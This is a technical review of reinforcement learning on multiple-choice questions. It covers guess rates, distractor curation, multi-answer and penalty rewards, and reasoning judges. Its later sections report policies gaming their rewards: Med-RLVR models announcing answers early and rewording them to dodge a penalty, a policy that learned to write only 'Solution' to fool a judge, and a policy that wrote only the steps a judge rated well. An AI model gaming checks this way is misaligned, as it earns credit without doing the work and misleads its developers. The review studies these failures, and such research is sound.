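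## The case for keeping the options and strengthening the wrong ones

A developer who rewrites a multiple-choice question in open form discards the wrong answers, which good examiners choose carefully. A medical question may offer three wrong diagnoses that share most of the patient's symptoms, because examiners know that students confuse them with the right one. Guo and colleagues argue in the *Findings of ACL 2026* that such distractors are useful in training. A policy that reasons badly tends to choose one of them and gets no reward, so the update discourages the mistake.

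In the formula for the guess rate, g = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n, λ is the share of flawed rollouts that choose at random, n is the number of options, and s is how often the other flawed rollouts choose the right option. A developer can lower the guess rate by offering more options, which raises n, or by writing more tempting distractors, which lowers s. If half of the flawed rollouts choose at random, ten options with weak distractors (s = 50%) have the same guess rate, 30%, as two options with a strong distractor (s = 10%). With four options and s = 10%, the guess rate is 17.5%. That is less than the 25% for blind choice, because flawed reasoning leads to a distractor more often than chance would.

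This argument has a gap because open-ended questions also penalize mistakes. In the problem about x² − y² = 2001, a policy that misses the pair 29 × 69 answers 1391 and gets no reward, whether or not 1391 is a listed option. A distractor adds information only if the policy would choose it from a list but would not produce it unprompted. This is plausible for two diseases with similar symptoms and less plausible for arithmetic.

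### Developers who train on multiple choice

Several large developers keep multiple-choice questions, at least for science. The data table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts, of which 22,000 are multiple-choice science questions. Nearly half of these science questions are about chemistry and almost a third are about biology. Another 15,000 prompts test logic, and those that DeepSeek collected from the web, such as brain teasers, are also multiple choice.

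NVIDIA relies on multiple-choice questions even more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on a small open reasoning model, lists 135,000 of them on science and technology, which NVIDIA generated from reference documents. This is the report's largest reinforcement learning set, ahead of 121,000 competition mathematics problems. But the developers fixed each subject's share of a training batch, so the set's size doesn't show its share of the training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses the same questions and adds harder scientific problems. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also took fine-tuning problems from the exam collection of Su and colleagues, who had removed the options, so the company isn't committed to one format.

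NVIDIA's ordering of questions may unintentionally favour strong distractors. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA dropped questions that the starting model always answered correctly, then gradually shifted training from questions with high pass rates to questions with low ones. A pass rate well below chance means that the model picks a wrong option more often than it would by guessing. Late in training, this schedule therefore selects questions with strong distractors, along with questions whose reference answer is wrong.

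*GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that, for a small test model, training only on a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice science questions gave the best score on GPQA Diamond, clearly ahead of training on data of mixed quality. The paper credits both the quality and the type of the data, but the experiment can't separate their effects. GPQA Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, which favours a model that has practised the format.

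In medicine, the projects AlphaMed and Med-RLVR trained directly on multiple-choice questions, as Guo and colleagues note.

### How many options to offer

To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues varied it while keeping the questions the same. They took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions of each question with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and a random selection of distractors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B with GRPO on each version and tested every trained model on all five. The table shows accuracy on the two-option and ten-option tests.

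| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% | 77.61% | 46.66% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 56.19% | 72.15% | 48.57% |
| 6 | 79.57% | 57.87% | 71.17% | 49.68% |
| 8 | 76.76% | 58.17% | 67.68% | 48.37% |
| 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% | 68.68% | 50.07% |

The models did best when the test had about as many options as the training questions. Llama always scored highest when the numbers matched exactly, and Qwen2 nearly always did best at or next to the matching number. Lucky rewards therefore don't seem to be the main problem, because if they were, training on longer lists of options should have produced better models on every test. Llama averaged 63.1% over the five tests after training on two options and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on four or more. Qwen2's averages ranged from 57.2%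 to 59.2% and were higher after training on two options than on eight or ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers overestimate the importance of the number of options.

Part of the mismatch comes from which letters the models learned to choose. When the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J, both models picked A and B too often after training on two options, but chose almost evenly after training on ten. This is a prior over answer labels, which arises because no letter after B ever earns a reward in two-option training. It can't explain why Qwen2 scored 9 points lower on two-option questions after training on ten options than after training on two. Training on pairs seems to have made the model better at comparing pairs, and that skill did not carry over to longer lists.

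A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. Training on two options raised its accuracy on two-option questions from 81.88% to 86.13%, but its accuracy on ten-option questions rose only from 62.63% to 62.92%. Training on ten options raised both scores, to 83.79% on two-option questions and 67.94% on ten-option questions.

Guo and colleagues recommend mixing the lengths when a developer doesn't know what format the finished model will be used on. With equal shares of all five versions, Llama averaged 66.02%, almost the same as with its best single length, and Qwen2 averaged 58.76%, slightly less than with its best single length.

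They also had each model write eight extra distractors for each two-option question and then train on the expanded questions. On the ten-option test, this raised Llama from 52.44% to 56.12% and Qwen2 from 46.66% to 50.71%. Qwen2 slightly exceeded its score from training on the original ten options, but Llama closed only about 60% of the gap between training on two options and training on the original ten. For Llama at least, the content of the options seems to matter as well as their number. Distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did no better than those the small models wrote for themselves.

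### How tempting the wrong option should be

The most direct test of distractor quality used only two options, the right answer and one distractor. Guo and colleagues first had a model answer each ten-option question eight times. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers, so if three of the model's four wrong answers were option F, F had a strength of 75%. They then trained the policy on the right answer paired with the weakest distractor, a random one or the strongest one. Eight answers cannot cover nine distractors, so the model had never chosen the weakest one on any question.

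| Distractors kept | Llama | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest for the policy | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| A random one | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| The strongest for the policy | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| The strongest for the other small model | 52.25% | 46.94% |
| The strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |
| All nine | 58.61% | 50.07% |

All the scores come from the ten-option test. Weak distractors clearly lowered scores compared with random ones, by about 3 points for Llama and almost 7 for Qwen2. The strongest distractor beat a random one by only 0.78 points for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen2, or about 11 and 5 of the 1,413 questions, which could be chance. Guo and colleagues infer that distractors work best when they match the policy's own errors, because those that were strong for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse than random ones, but these differences are also small.

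Random distractors did surprisingly well, given that many of them must have been options the model never chose. One possible reason is that eight answers measure a distractor's strength poorly, and don't measure it at all on questions the model always got right. Another is that choosing the most tempting distractor also selects options that are arguably correct, including cases where the answer key is wrong.

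Guo and colleagues found that when they trained with the weakest distractors, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. With the strongest distractors or with all ten options, that share stayed lower and the responses stayed longer. This fits the worry, which Reflection raised but did not test, that easy elimination discourages reasoning. But easy questions may need less reasoning, and the policy may also have run out of questions to learn from. At a pass rate of 95%, all eight rollouts in a group pass on 66% of questions, compared with 10% at a pass rate of 75%.

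More direct evidence of spurious rewards comes from a sample of 400 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether each answer and its reasoning were correct, and people then checked the verdicts. Increasing the number of options from two to ten reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 0.241 to 0.095. A blind guess is one-fifth as likely to succeed with ten options as with two, but the rate fell only by a factor of 2.5. Either flawed reasoning became more common on the longer lists or the models ruled out some of the options before guessing.

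The paper's claim that strong distractors make training effective "even with 2-way questions" is only partly supported. Its best two-option runs finished 5.4 points behind the ten-option run for Llama and 3.1 points behind for Qwen2. Much of that gap may be due to the change in format, because the models trained on two options and were tested on ten. A test on open-ended questions would have removed this disadvantage. Without the two models' scores before training, it is also unclear how much the two-option runs improved either model, if at all. The experiment does establish that a question is poor for training when nobody would choose its distractor.

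### Replacing distractors that nobody chooses

Guo and colleagues used this finding to design a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation. It rewrites only the wrong options, in seven rounds before training begins. They applied it to MedQA, a set of four-option questions from medical examinations.

1. **Measure.** The policy answers the question several times by giving only a letter, without reasoning. The procedure computes each distractor's strength and keeps only those that attracted at least one wrong answer.
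2. **Fill.** If fewer than three distractors remain, a language model writes as many new ones as are missing. The policy answers the question again with the new list, and only the new distractors that attract wrong answers stay.
3. **Replace.** Once there are three working distractors, the language model writes one candidate to take the place of the weakest. The candidate stays if it turns out to be stronger.
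4. **Check the meaning.** A language model compares each new distractor with the right answer and rejects it if the two mean the same.
5. **Select.** After the last round, the procedure looks back over all the versions. Among those with the most working distractors, it selects the one on which the policy scored lowest, and fills any empty places with the original options.

In one of the paper's examples, a man who had a heart attack five days earlier returns with dizziness and low blood pressure. A catheter shows extra oxygen in the artery to his lungs, which points to a hole in the wall between the lower chambers of his heart. The right answer is the murmur this hole produces. With the original options, the policy chose it every time. One of the new distractors describes the murmur of a leaking mitral valve, which can also follow a heart attack. A solver has to use the oxygen reading to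 reject it, so the policy can no longer succeed by recognising the only murmur that fits a recent heart attack. The language model that wrote this distractor wrongly attributed the right answer to a leaking mitral valve, but the distractor was still useful.

The check for meaning is necessary because the most tempting distractor is a second right answer. On 5,000 MedQA questions, the check caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the right answer, across 222 questions. Most were medical synonyms, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1" and "temporal arteritis" for "giant cell arteritis".

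The check probably misses some distractors that are also correct. The prompt tells the model to reject a distractor only if it means exactly the same as the answer, and to count any difference in specificity or scope as a difference in meaning. If the answer is "ibuprofen", the distractor "a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug" would pass, as would a different drug that works equally well. The later steps then favour such options, because choosing them is marked wrong, which lowers the pass rate. Suppose that valid reasoning leads to the unintended right answer half the time and that flawed reasoning earns a reward 10% of the time. J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing on a yes/no question.

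On 200 pairs of responses to MedQA questions, the new distractors reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 0.260 to 0.110, about as much as increasing the number of options from two to ten did on MMLU-Pro. The effect on accuracy, averaged over five medical tests, was smaller.

| Model | Before training | Trained with original options | Trained with new distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 39.39% | 40.89% | 42.62% |
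| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.63% | 49.45% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are the differences between the last column and the first. Compared with ordinary training on the same questions, the new distractors added 1.73 and 2.45 points. Guo and colleagues repeated their runs three times to show that the gains are stable, but their repeated "standard RLVR" baseline averages 39.33% and 48.59%, which matches the untrained models. The repeated runs therefore don't show whether the new distractors reliably beat the old ones.

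Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.91% on the medical tests after training with the original options and 55.14% after training with distractors it had written itself. On law questions, the same model's score rose from 68.32% to 71.05%, but the law test had only about 100 questions, so the difference is about three answers. Strengthening the distractors also led to higher average scores than three ways of converting the questions to open form. It took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training on the same hardware.

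Larger models did not write clearly better distractors. Llama averaged 52.49% with its own distractors and about 51.9% with those from each of four larger models. Qwen2 scored 42.39% with its own and between 41.51% and 42.62% with the others.

This weakens the argument from expert knowledge. The procedure replaces an examiner's distractor whenever the policy doesn't choose it, using text from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If this improves training, the useful information is about the policy's own mistakes, and examiners supply it only where models and students make the same mistakes. That information also goes out of date, because the procedure measures a distractor's strength only once, before training, and the policy may choose the distractor much less often after a few hundred updates.

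### Turning other material into choices

Some researchers go further and turn material that had no options into multiple-choice questions, because a program can check which letter the model chose even where it could not check a response to the original task.

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned writing and conversation tasks, which have no single right answer, into two-option questions. They started with about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with one response a judge had preferred and one the judge had rejected. The policy is given the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and picks the better one. It is rewarded if its choice matches the recorded preference. The rejected response is a real attempt at the task, so the policy usually can't rule it out easily, but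 a random guess is still right half the time.

For such tasks, the policy usually writes responses and a reward model scores them. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain over this method of 3.29 points on seven tests for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The gain was 2.30 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model that had not been trained to reason. But nearly half of the 3.29-point gain comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. The two runs also used mostly different prompts, and when both drew on the same prompts, the gain was 1.75 points.

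The method also needs a reward model. When the policy trained only on comparisons, its final responses became very short, since a single letter was enough to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small set of ordinary writing prompts, scored by a reward model, and gave them a weight of 0.1. They also tested whether the recorded preferences alone could explain the gain by training on the same pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response without any reasoning about the choice. That reached an average of 33.77, against 40.76 for their method. A model does seem to learn something about writing responses by comparing them, at least if it already reasons well.

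In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to create more reasoning problems. Mathematical proofs, textbook explanations and programs without test cases are hard to check automatically, so developers usually leave them out of RLVR. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 remove several important steps from such a text and write at least ten plausible but wrong replacements. The policy has to pick the passage that fits the gap. This method produced more than 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science.

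Lu and colleagues first considered having the policy fill the gap without any options and a model judge what it wrote. The policy they tested failed all 16 attempts on over 83% of the mathematics questions, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. With three options, most questions were too easy, since the policy looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine options, over 70% of the questions produced both right and wrong answers, so they chose that format.

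However, a mixture of right and wrong answers doesn't show that the policy was reasoning, because blind guessing among nine options would produce such a mixture on 85% of questions with 16 attempts each. A solver can also still eliminate options from a long list. In one published example, the task is to find a missing equation in the reaction of ammonia with a copper salt. Two of the three distractors shown in the paper have different numbers of hydrogen atoms on the two sides, so a solver can reject them without knowing how ammonia behaves in water. Checking whether an equation balances is still a useful habit in chemistry, though.

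Lu and colleagues tested the questions on models that had stopped improving. One model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours. In 1,100 more hours on the same data, it gained 0.13 points in science. With the new questions added, it gained 3.48 points. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 71.65% on mathematics tests when its progress stalled. Further training on the old data lowered its average to 70.36%, while adding the new questions raised it to 73.83%, though that run was also longer (270 steps rather than 156).

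Most of these tests are not multiple choice, so the benefit carried over to other formats more readily than one would expect from the experiments of Guo and colleagues, probably because the policy kept training on ordinary open-ended problems alongside the new ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because a model that has learned all it can from its old problems may benefit from any fresh ones. Lu and colleagues also don't describe a check for distractors that happen to be correct. They judged GPT-5's questions good enough to use without further processing, except for those drawn from noisy web pages, from which they removed the questions that the policy always answered correctly.

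*CasePlay* (2026) includes writing the options in the training. One model, the proposer, writes multiple-choice questions from published medical case reports, and another, the reasoner, answers them without seeing the report. The proposer gets its largest reward for difficulty when the reasoner is right half the time. On its own, this would also reward questions on which the reasoner rules out all but two options and then guesses. *CasePlay* therefore adds a reward for quality, based on whether a question requires several clinical clues, takes more than one step of reasoning and has plausible distractors. The reasoner itself scores quality, so if it wrongly judges a distractor implausible, it can lower the reward for a good question.

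## The case for changing what earns the reward

Even with strong distractors, a rollout that guesses the right answer earns the same reward as one that derives it. Some researchers therefore think the problem lies in the reward rather than the question. They keep guessable questions in the training set but require more than a correct answer for the full reward.

Changing what earns the reward can also address lucky answers that no change of format would prevent. For example, Ding and colleagues found solutions with flawed reasoning but correct final answers on mathematics questions with integer answers.

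### Several answers for one reward

If a rollout must get m independent true/false answers right to earn its reward, the guess rate falls from 1/2 to 2^−m, which is 6.25% for four answers and 0.8% for seven. When 5% of rollouts reason validly (v = 5%), requiring four answers cuts the spurious share of rewards from 90% to 54%, and requiring seven cuts it to 13%. These shares assume that one piece of valid reasoning settles all the answers.

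Researchers used this rule before RLVR, when they trained models to translate sentences into programs. In the Natural Language for Visual Reasoning (NLVR) task, each example combines an image of coloured shapes with a sentence, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall", and a label, true or false. The model writes a program that searches a list of the shapes, and it earns a reward if the program returns the right label. The dataset doesn't include correct programs. Since there are only two labels, many programs that don't match the sentence's meaning still return the right label by chance, and researchers call these spurious programs.

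The NLVR dataset pairs each sentence with four different images, each labelled true or false. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) rewarded a program only if it gave the right label for all four, which cut the chance of accidental success from 1/2 to 1/16. When they rewarded each image separately, accuracy on the development set fell from 85.7% to 58.2%, barely above the 55.3% that comes from always answering "true". The share of sentences with all four labels right fell from 67.4% to 11.2%.

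With the stricter reward alone, a model trained from scratch reached only 53.2%, partly because it had trouble finding any correct programs to learn from. Goldman and colleagues overcame this by annotating 106 sentence patterns by hand, generating about 6,000 training examples from them, and reusing program patterns that had earned rewards before. A similar difficulty arises under GRPO, since a stricter reward leaves more groups in which every rollout fails.

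The figure of 1/16 also assumes that a wrong program has an independent chance of failing on each image. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021), a later paper on the same task, treats success on all four images as evidence that a program is correct, because a spurious program is unlikely to label all four correctly. But some wrong programs are nearly right. For the sentence "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items", one program checked only for a box with three blue items, which gives the wrong label only if a box has the blue items and no yellow circle.

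The published scores roughly show how much this matters. On sentences where the best model got at least one image wrong, it was right on about 56% of the images, while coin flips would be right on 47% under the same condition. If every wrong program had the same chance of being right on each image, the 56% figure would put that chance at about 63%. About 16% of wrong programs would then pass all four images, compared with 6% for coin flips.

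In *DeepTheorem*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to mathematical proofs in ordinary language, but only when they test a model. They create variants of each theorem whose truth or falsity follows from the original. If a theorem concludes that x > 1, one variant might conclude that x > 0, which follows from it, and another that x < 1, which contradicts it. The model must prove or disprove each statement separately, and it passes only if all its verdicts are right. The three test sets average between 2.7 and 3.5 statements per theorem, and random verdicts would score between 11% and 17%.

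In training, Zhang and colleagues reward each statement on its own. The model ends its proof with "proved" or "disproved" and earns 1 if the verdict matches the label, so a random guess between the two earns the reward half the time. This reward misses errors in the proof itself, including one in a proof by the trained model that the paper calls clear and correct. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with integer coefficients, and asks whether applying it k times can leave more than n integers unchanged. The model correctly answers that it can't, but its argument relies on the false claim that at most n integers ever enter a repeating cycle under P. For x² − 2, which has degree 2, the five integers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 all do.

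Extending the stricter rule to training would take a lot of compute. An NLVR program can run on four images with almost no extra compute, but a model has to write a new proof for every variant of a theorem. Putting all the variants in one prompt would take less compute, but it would make the answers easier to guess. A policy that sees x > 1, x > 0 and x < 1 together can tell that the first two verdicts should match and the third should be the opposite, so it has a one-in-two chance of guessing all three correctly.

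The same problem affects the true/false lists that Liu and colleagues use for questions that can't be answered without their options. If the policy has learned that exactly one of five statements is true, its chance of guessing the whole list correctly is 1/5, as in the original multiple-choice question, rather than 1/32. Partial credit would make the problem worse, because a policy could mark all five statements false and get four right without finding the true one.

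In *Proof2Hybrid*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately tell the model how many items are correct. Each question in their algebraic geometry benchmark has six statements, most with proofs, and exactly two are correct. A blind guess among the 15 possible pairs succeeds 6.7% of the time. Keeping the number secret would lower this to 1.6%, but models differ in strictness. Some reject a proof for any ambiguity, while others excuse a real mistake as a typo. A model that knows the number only has to rank the items. All six come from different sources, so the model can't find the altered ones by comparing versions of the same proof.

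| What the rollout must get right | What a guesser knows | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| One true/false answer | Nothing | 50% |
| Four independent true/false answers | Nothing | 6.25% |
| Three variants of a theorem in one prompt | How their truth values are related | 50% |
| Five true/false answers | Exactly one is true | 20% |
| Six true/false answers | Exactly two are true | 6.7% |
| Six true/false answers | Exactly two are true, and which one of them is | 20% |

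### A penalty for wrong guesses

Examiners sometimes deduct marks for wrong answers to make guessing unprofitable. Suppose a right answer to a question with k options scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A blind guess then scores on average

1/k − c × (k − 1)/k

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, a blind guess among k options has an expected score of zero when c = 1/(k − 1). The penalty is then 1/3 for four options, 1/4 for five and 1 for a yes/no question. A policy that reasons validly with probability v and otherwise guesses blindly has an average score of v. On average, the penalty makes the same correction as the formula v = (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the policy's accuracy and g is the probability that a blind guess is correct.

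If every rollout is either right or wrong, changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1/3 has no effect in ordinary GRPO. The change only shifts and stretches the reward scale. Subtracting the group's average cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the stretch. For example, if two of eight rollouts are right, the advantages are 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one with either reward for wrong answers.

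Dropping the division would not help much. The reward gap between a right and a wrong answer on a question with k options would become k/(k − 1), which is 2 for yes/no questions and 1.33 for four options. The penalty would therefore still produce the largest updates on the most guessable questions.

A penalty for wrong answers matters once the policy can decline to answer and receive a third reward value. If declining earns 0 and the penalty is c, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With the examiners' penalty, this threshold is 1/k for a question with k options, so a policy that eliminates even one wrong option gains on average by guessing. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so a policy that has narrowed four options to two gains nothing on average by guessing.

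Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested such a reward on factual questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of uncertainty 0. In the comparison run, an admission earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on the CRAG question set and tested it on CRAG and three other sets, with and without documents to consult.

| Test | Reward values | Right | Wrong | Declined |
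|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with documents | Two | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| CRAG, with documents | Three | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Average of four sets, with documents | Two | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of four sets, with documents | Three | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Average of four sets, without documents | Two | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of four sets, without documents | Three | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

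The third reward value prevented far more wrong answers than right ones. With documents, the share of right answers fell by 7.8 points on average and the share of wrong ones by 28.9. If the two models otherwise behaved alike, the second model would have correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions it declined, well below the 50% above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

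As expected, the model declined more questions when an admission was worth more. An admission worth −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering to 25%, and one worth 0.5 raises it to 75%. On CRAG, the model declined 15.4% of the questions at −0.5 and 33.7% at 0.5.

CRAG also includes questions that name their candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. On these, the original model was right 49.5% of the time, and the model trained with the three-value reward was right 68.9% of the time. The share of wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Declining to guess can't explain most of the improvement, because the share of declined questions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Wei and colleagues give no score for the two-value reward on these questions, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for much of the gain. The percentages suggest there were only about a hundred such questions.

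Penalizing wrong answers makes verifier errors more harmful. When the researchers replaced their model judge with a simple rule, the trained model stopped giving right answers and declined about 96% of the questions. The rule probably rejected so many reasonable wordings that answering earned less reward on average than declining. This is less of a danger in multiple choice, where the answer is a letter and easy to check.

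A more serious objection, for a developer who wants better reasoning, is that the policy may learn to decline a question before it learns to solve it. On a four-option question with v = 5%, the policy passes about 29% of the time, so with a penalty of 1, trying earns −0.43 on average. The examiners' penalty of 1/3 avoids this because trying still earns 0.05, but it also still rewards elimination. A guess between two remaining options earns 0.33 on average, more than six times what the policy earns overall.

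### Checking the reasoning

*FAPO*, by Ding and colleagues, addresses lucky answers more directly. A second model looks for the first wrong step in each rollout that has the right answer. A right answer earns 1 if the reasoning is valid and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer earns −1. Because the reward has three values, GRPO's normalization doesn't cancel the difference between valid and flawed reasoning.

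Ding and colleagues chose 0 instead of −1 for correct answers with flawed reasoning because they think that lucky answers help a policy early in training, before it can produce valid solutions. A reward of 0 is above the group average when wrong rollouts outnumber valid ones, and below it when valid ones outnumber wrong ones. For example, if one rollout in eight is valid, two are flawed but right and five are wrong, the average is −0.5. If four are valid, two are flawed but right and two are wrong, the average is 0.25.

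On guessable questions this change comes late. If the policy guesses blindly whenever its reasoning fails, lucky guesses have a positive advantage until v reaches 43% on four-option questions and 33% on yes/no questions. The update therefore reinforces lucky guesses while they make up the largest share of rewards. Guessing still has a negative advantage on average, and an accurate judge would strengthen that signal. At v = 5%, the judge would widen the gap between the average advantages of valid reasoning and guessing from 1.7 to 3.1 with four options and from 1.0 to 2.6 on yes/no questions. Treating a flawed success as a failure would widen it to 4.6 in both cases.

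The experiments support a harsher penalty too. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with ordinary rewards, 36.8 with *FAPO*'s standard setting and 39.6 when the change came at half the usual ratio of valid to wrong rollouts. Under that last setting, a flawed success earns −1/3 by the paper's formula. This weakens the argument that lucky answers are useful stepping stones, although progress was slower at first in an earlier trial that gave flawed successes −1.

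For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, checking the reasoning raised the average score on the six tests the researchers report from 51.0 to 54.8. They also had a judge measure how many of the model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning.

| Test | Answer format | Score, ordinary reward | Score, *FAPO* | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, *FAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Whole number | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
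| AIME 2025 | Whole number | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell sharply in mathematics but hardly changed in multiple choice, where it was highest. People who read 20 correct GPQA Diamond answers from each model found flawed reasoning in 10 with ordinary rewards and 7 with *FAPO*. The training questions were all mathematics with integer answers, so the policy was never trained to avoid the shortcuts that answer options make possible. The results show that checking the reasoning helps in mathematics, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work in training on multiple choice.

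### What the judge costs and what it misses

A large judge would slow training down, so Ding and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters. They took 85,000 solutions with correct answers and had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in each. They kept only the solutions on which three attempts agreed. To discourage the judge from guessing yes or no, they reduced its reward according to how far its chosen step was from the marked one.

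The trained judge found 91.4% of the flawed solutions in the test, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Before training, the same model found 97.9%, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, because it also flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Policies trained with that version of the judge did worse. Even with the trained judge, one in eight flagged solutions was valid, and this share would grow as the policy made fewer mistakes. The judge added less than 20% to the training time. This percentage is lower for policies that reason at length, because the judge's responses hardly get longer.

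A simpler check would test only whether the reasoning leads to the chosen answer, without judging each step. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested chose an answer that didn't match their reasoning on 18% of ordinary multiple-choice questions, and on 50% when the right option was replaced with "none of the above". In one case, a model's reasoning led to "forest", but it chose "home". A reward based on this check would catch a lucky guess that contradicts the reasoning. It would miss a policy that wrongly eliminates three options and so picks the fourth, or one that chooses a letter first and writes an argument to fit.

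Scoring the reasoning does not always improve the answers. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reasoning score to their reward, and truthfulness (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) fell slightly each time, from 37.2 to between 35.6 and 37.0. There may have been little to correct, because the final answer was already good evidence of sound reasoning. Before training, the reasoning behind right answers scored 92% for quality, compared with 12% for the reasoning behind wrong ones. The final answer is much weaker evidence on a test like GPQA Diamond, where nearly half the right answers had flawed reasoning.

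A policy can also learn to write what the judge scores highly. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues based the reward on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The policy learned to write only the steps it was confident in, and its progress stalled. *FAPO*'s simpler reward avoids that incentive, but its judge still looks for errors, and a bare guess such as "It is either B or C, so I will choose B" may not contain any.

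This weakness is less dangerous than it would be if a judge marked the final answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' run, where the policy learned to write only "Solution". *FAPO* uses a rule to compare the answer with the reference, so a policy that fools the judge can earn the full reward for a lucky answer but not for a wrong one.

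## Whether models trained on guessable questions learn to guess

Lucky answers may only add noise, which slows training but does little lasting harm, or they may teach the model to guess on questions it could have worked out. Both outcomes are possible in theory, because GRPO discourages blind guessing on average but reinforces any shortcut that passes more often than careful work. Training should change the model differently in each case.

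| Measure | If guessing becomes a habit | If lucky answers are noise |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Falls | Stays steady or grows |
| Agreement between reasoning and answer | Falls | Stays steady or improves |
| Accuracy without options | Stalls or falls while accuracy with options rises | Rises too, though perhaps by less |

None of these measures is decisive on its own. A short response isn't necessarily a guess, because a model that knows the answer can give it at once. A model can also choose an option first and then write reasoning to fit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, who developed ReVeL, a model had to name the medium of a painting. With "egg tempera" among the options, it described the matte finish and delicate colours as typical of egg tempera. When "none of the above" replaced that option, it described the same painting as typical of oil paint. The first response would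 pass a check on agreement, although its reasoning seems to have depended more on the options than on the painting.

### Shorter reasoning on medical questions

The clearest case of shrinking responses comes from *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model without instruction tuning, on 10,178 medical examination questions with more than four options each. Training used PPO, with a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in the wrong format.

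The model first learned the format and wrote at length, then became more concise. Next it began to open its reasoning with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and then explain the choice, and its reasoning became drastically shorter. Later it put a step-by-step analysis before the section meant for reasoning. By the end it had moved a concise version of the reasoning back into that section, but it still stated some answers at the start. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalize early answers, but the model started wording them differently. They saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not see long reasoning or the self-checking familiar from mathematics.

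They call the early answers reward hacking, but the verifier gave them no extra reward. One possible incentive is the penalty for drifting from the base model, which applied to every token, so a long response could receive a larger total penalty than a short one. Reasoning may also have added little to what the model could already recall or infer from the options. Penalizing wrong answers made early answers more common and slightly lowered accuracy.

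The trained model did more than pick letters at random. It matched a model that had learned from the same questions, through supervised fine-tuning, to answer without reasoning, and it scored about 8 points higher than that model on 818 health questions from another test, MMLU-Pro. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to new questions, though these were also multiple choice.

Results with the same kind of data were more favourable for AlphaMed, a pair of larger medical models. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B with GRPO on about 19,000 medical multiple-choice questions, rewarding only the final letter. The scores below include two difficult tests from which no training questions were taken.

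| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

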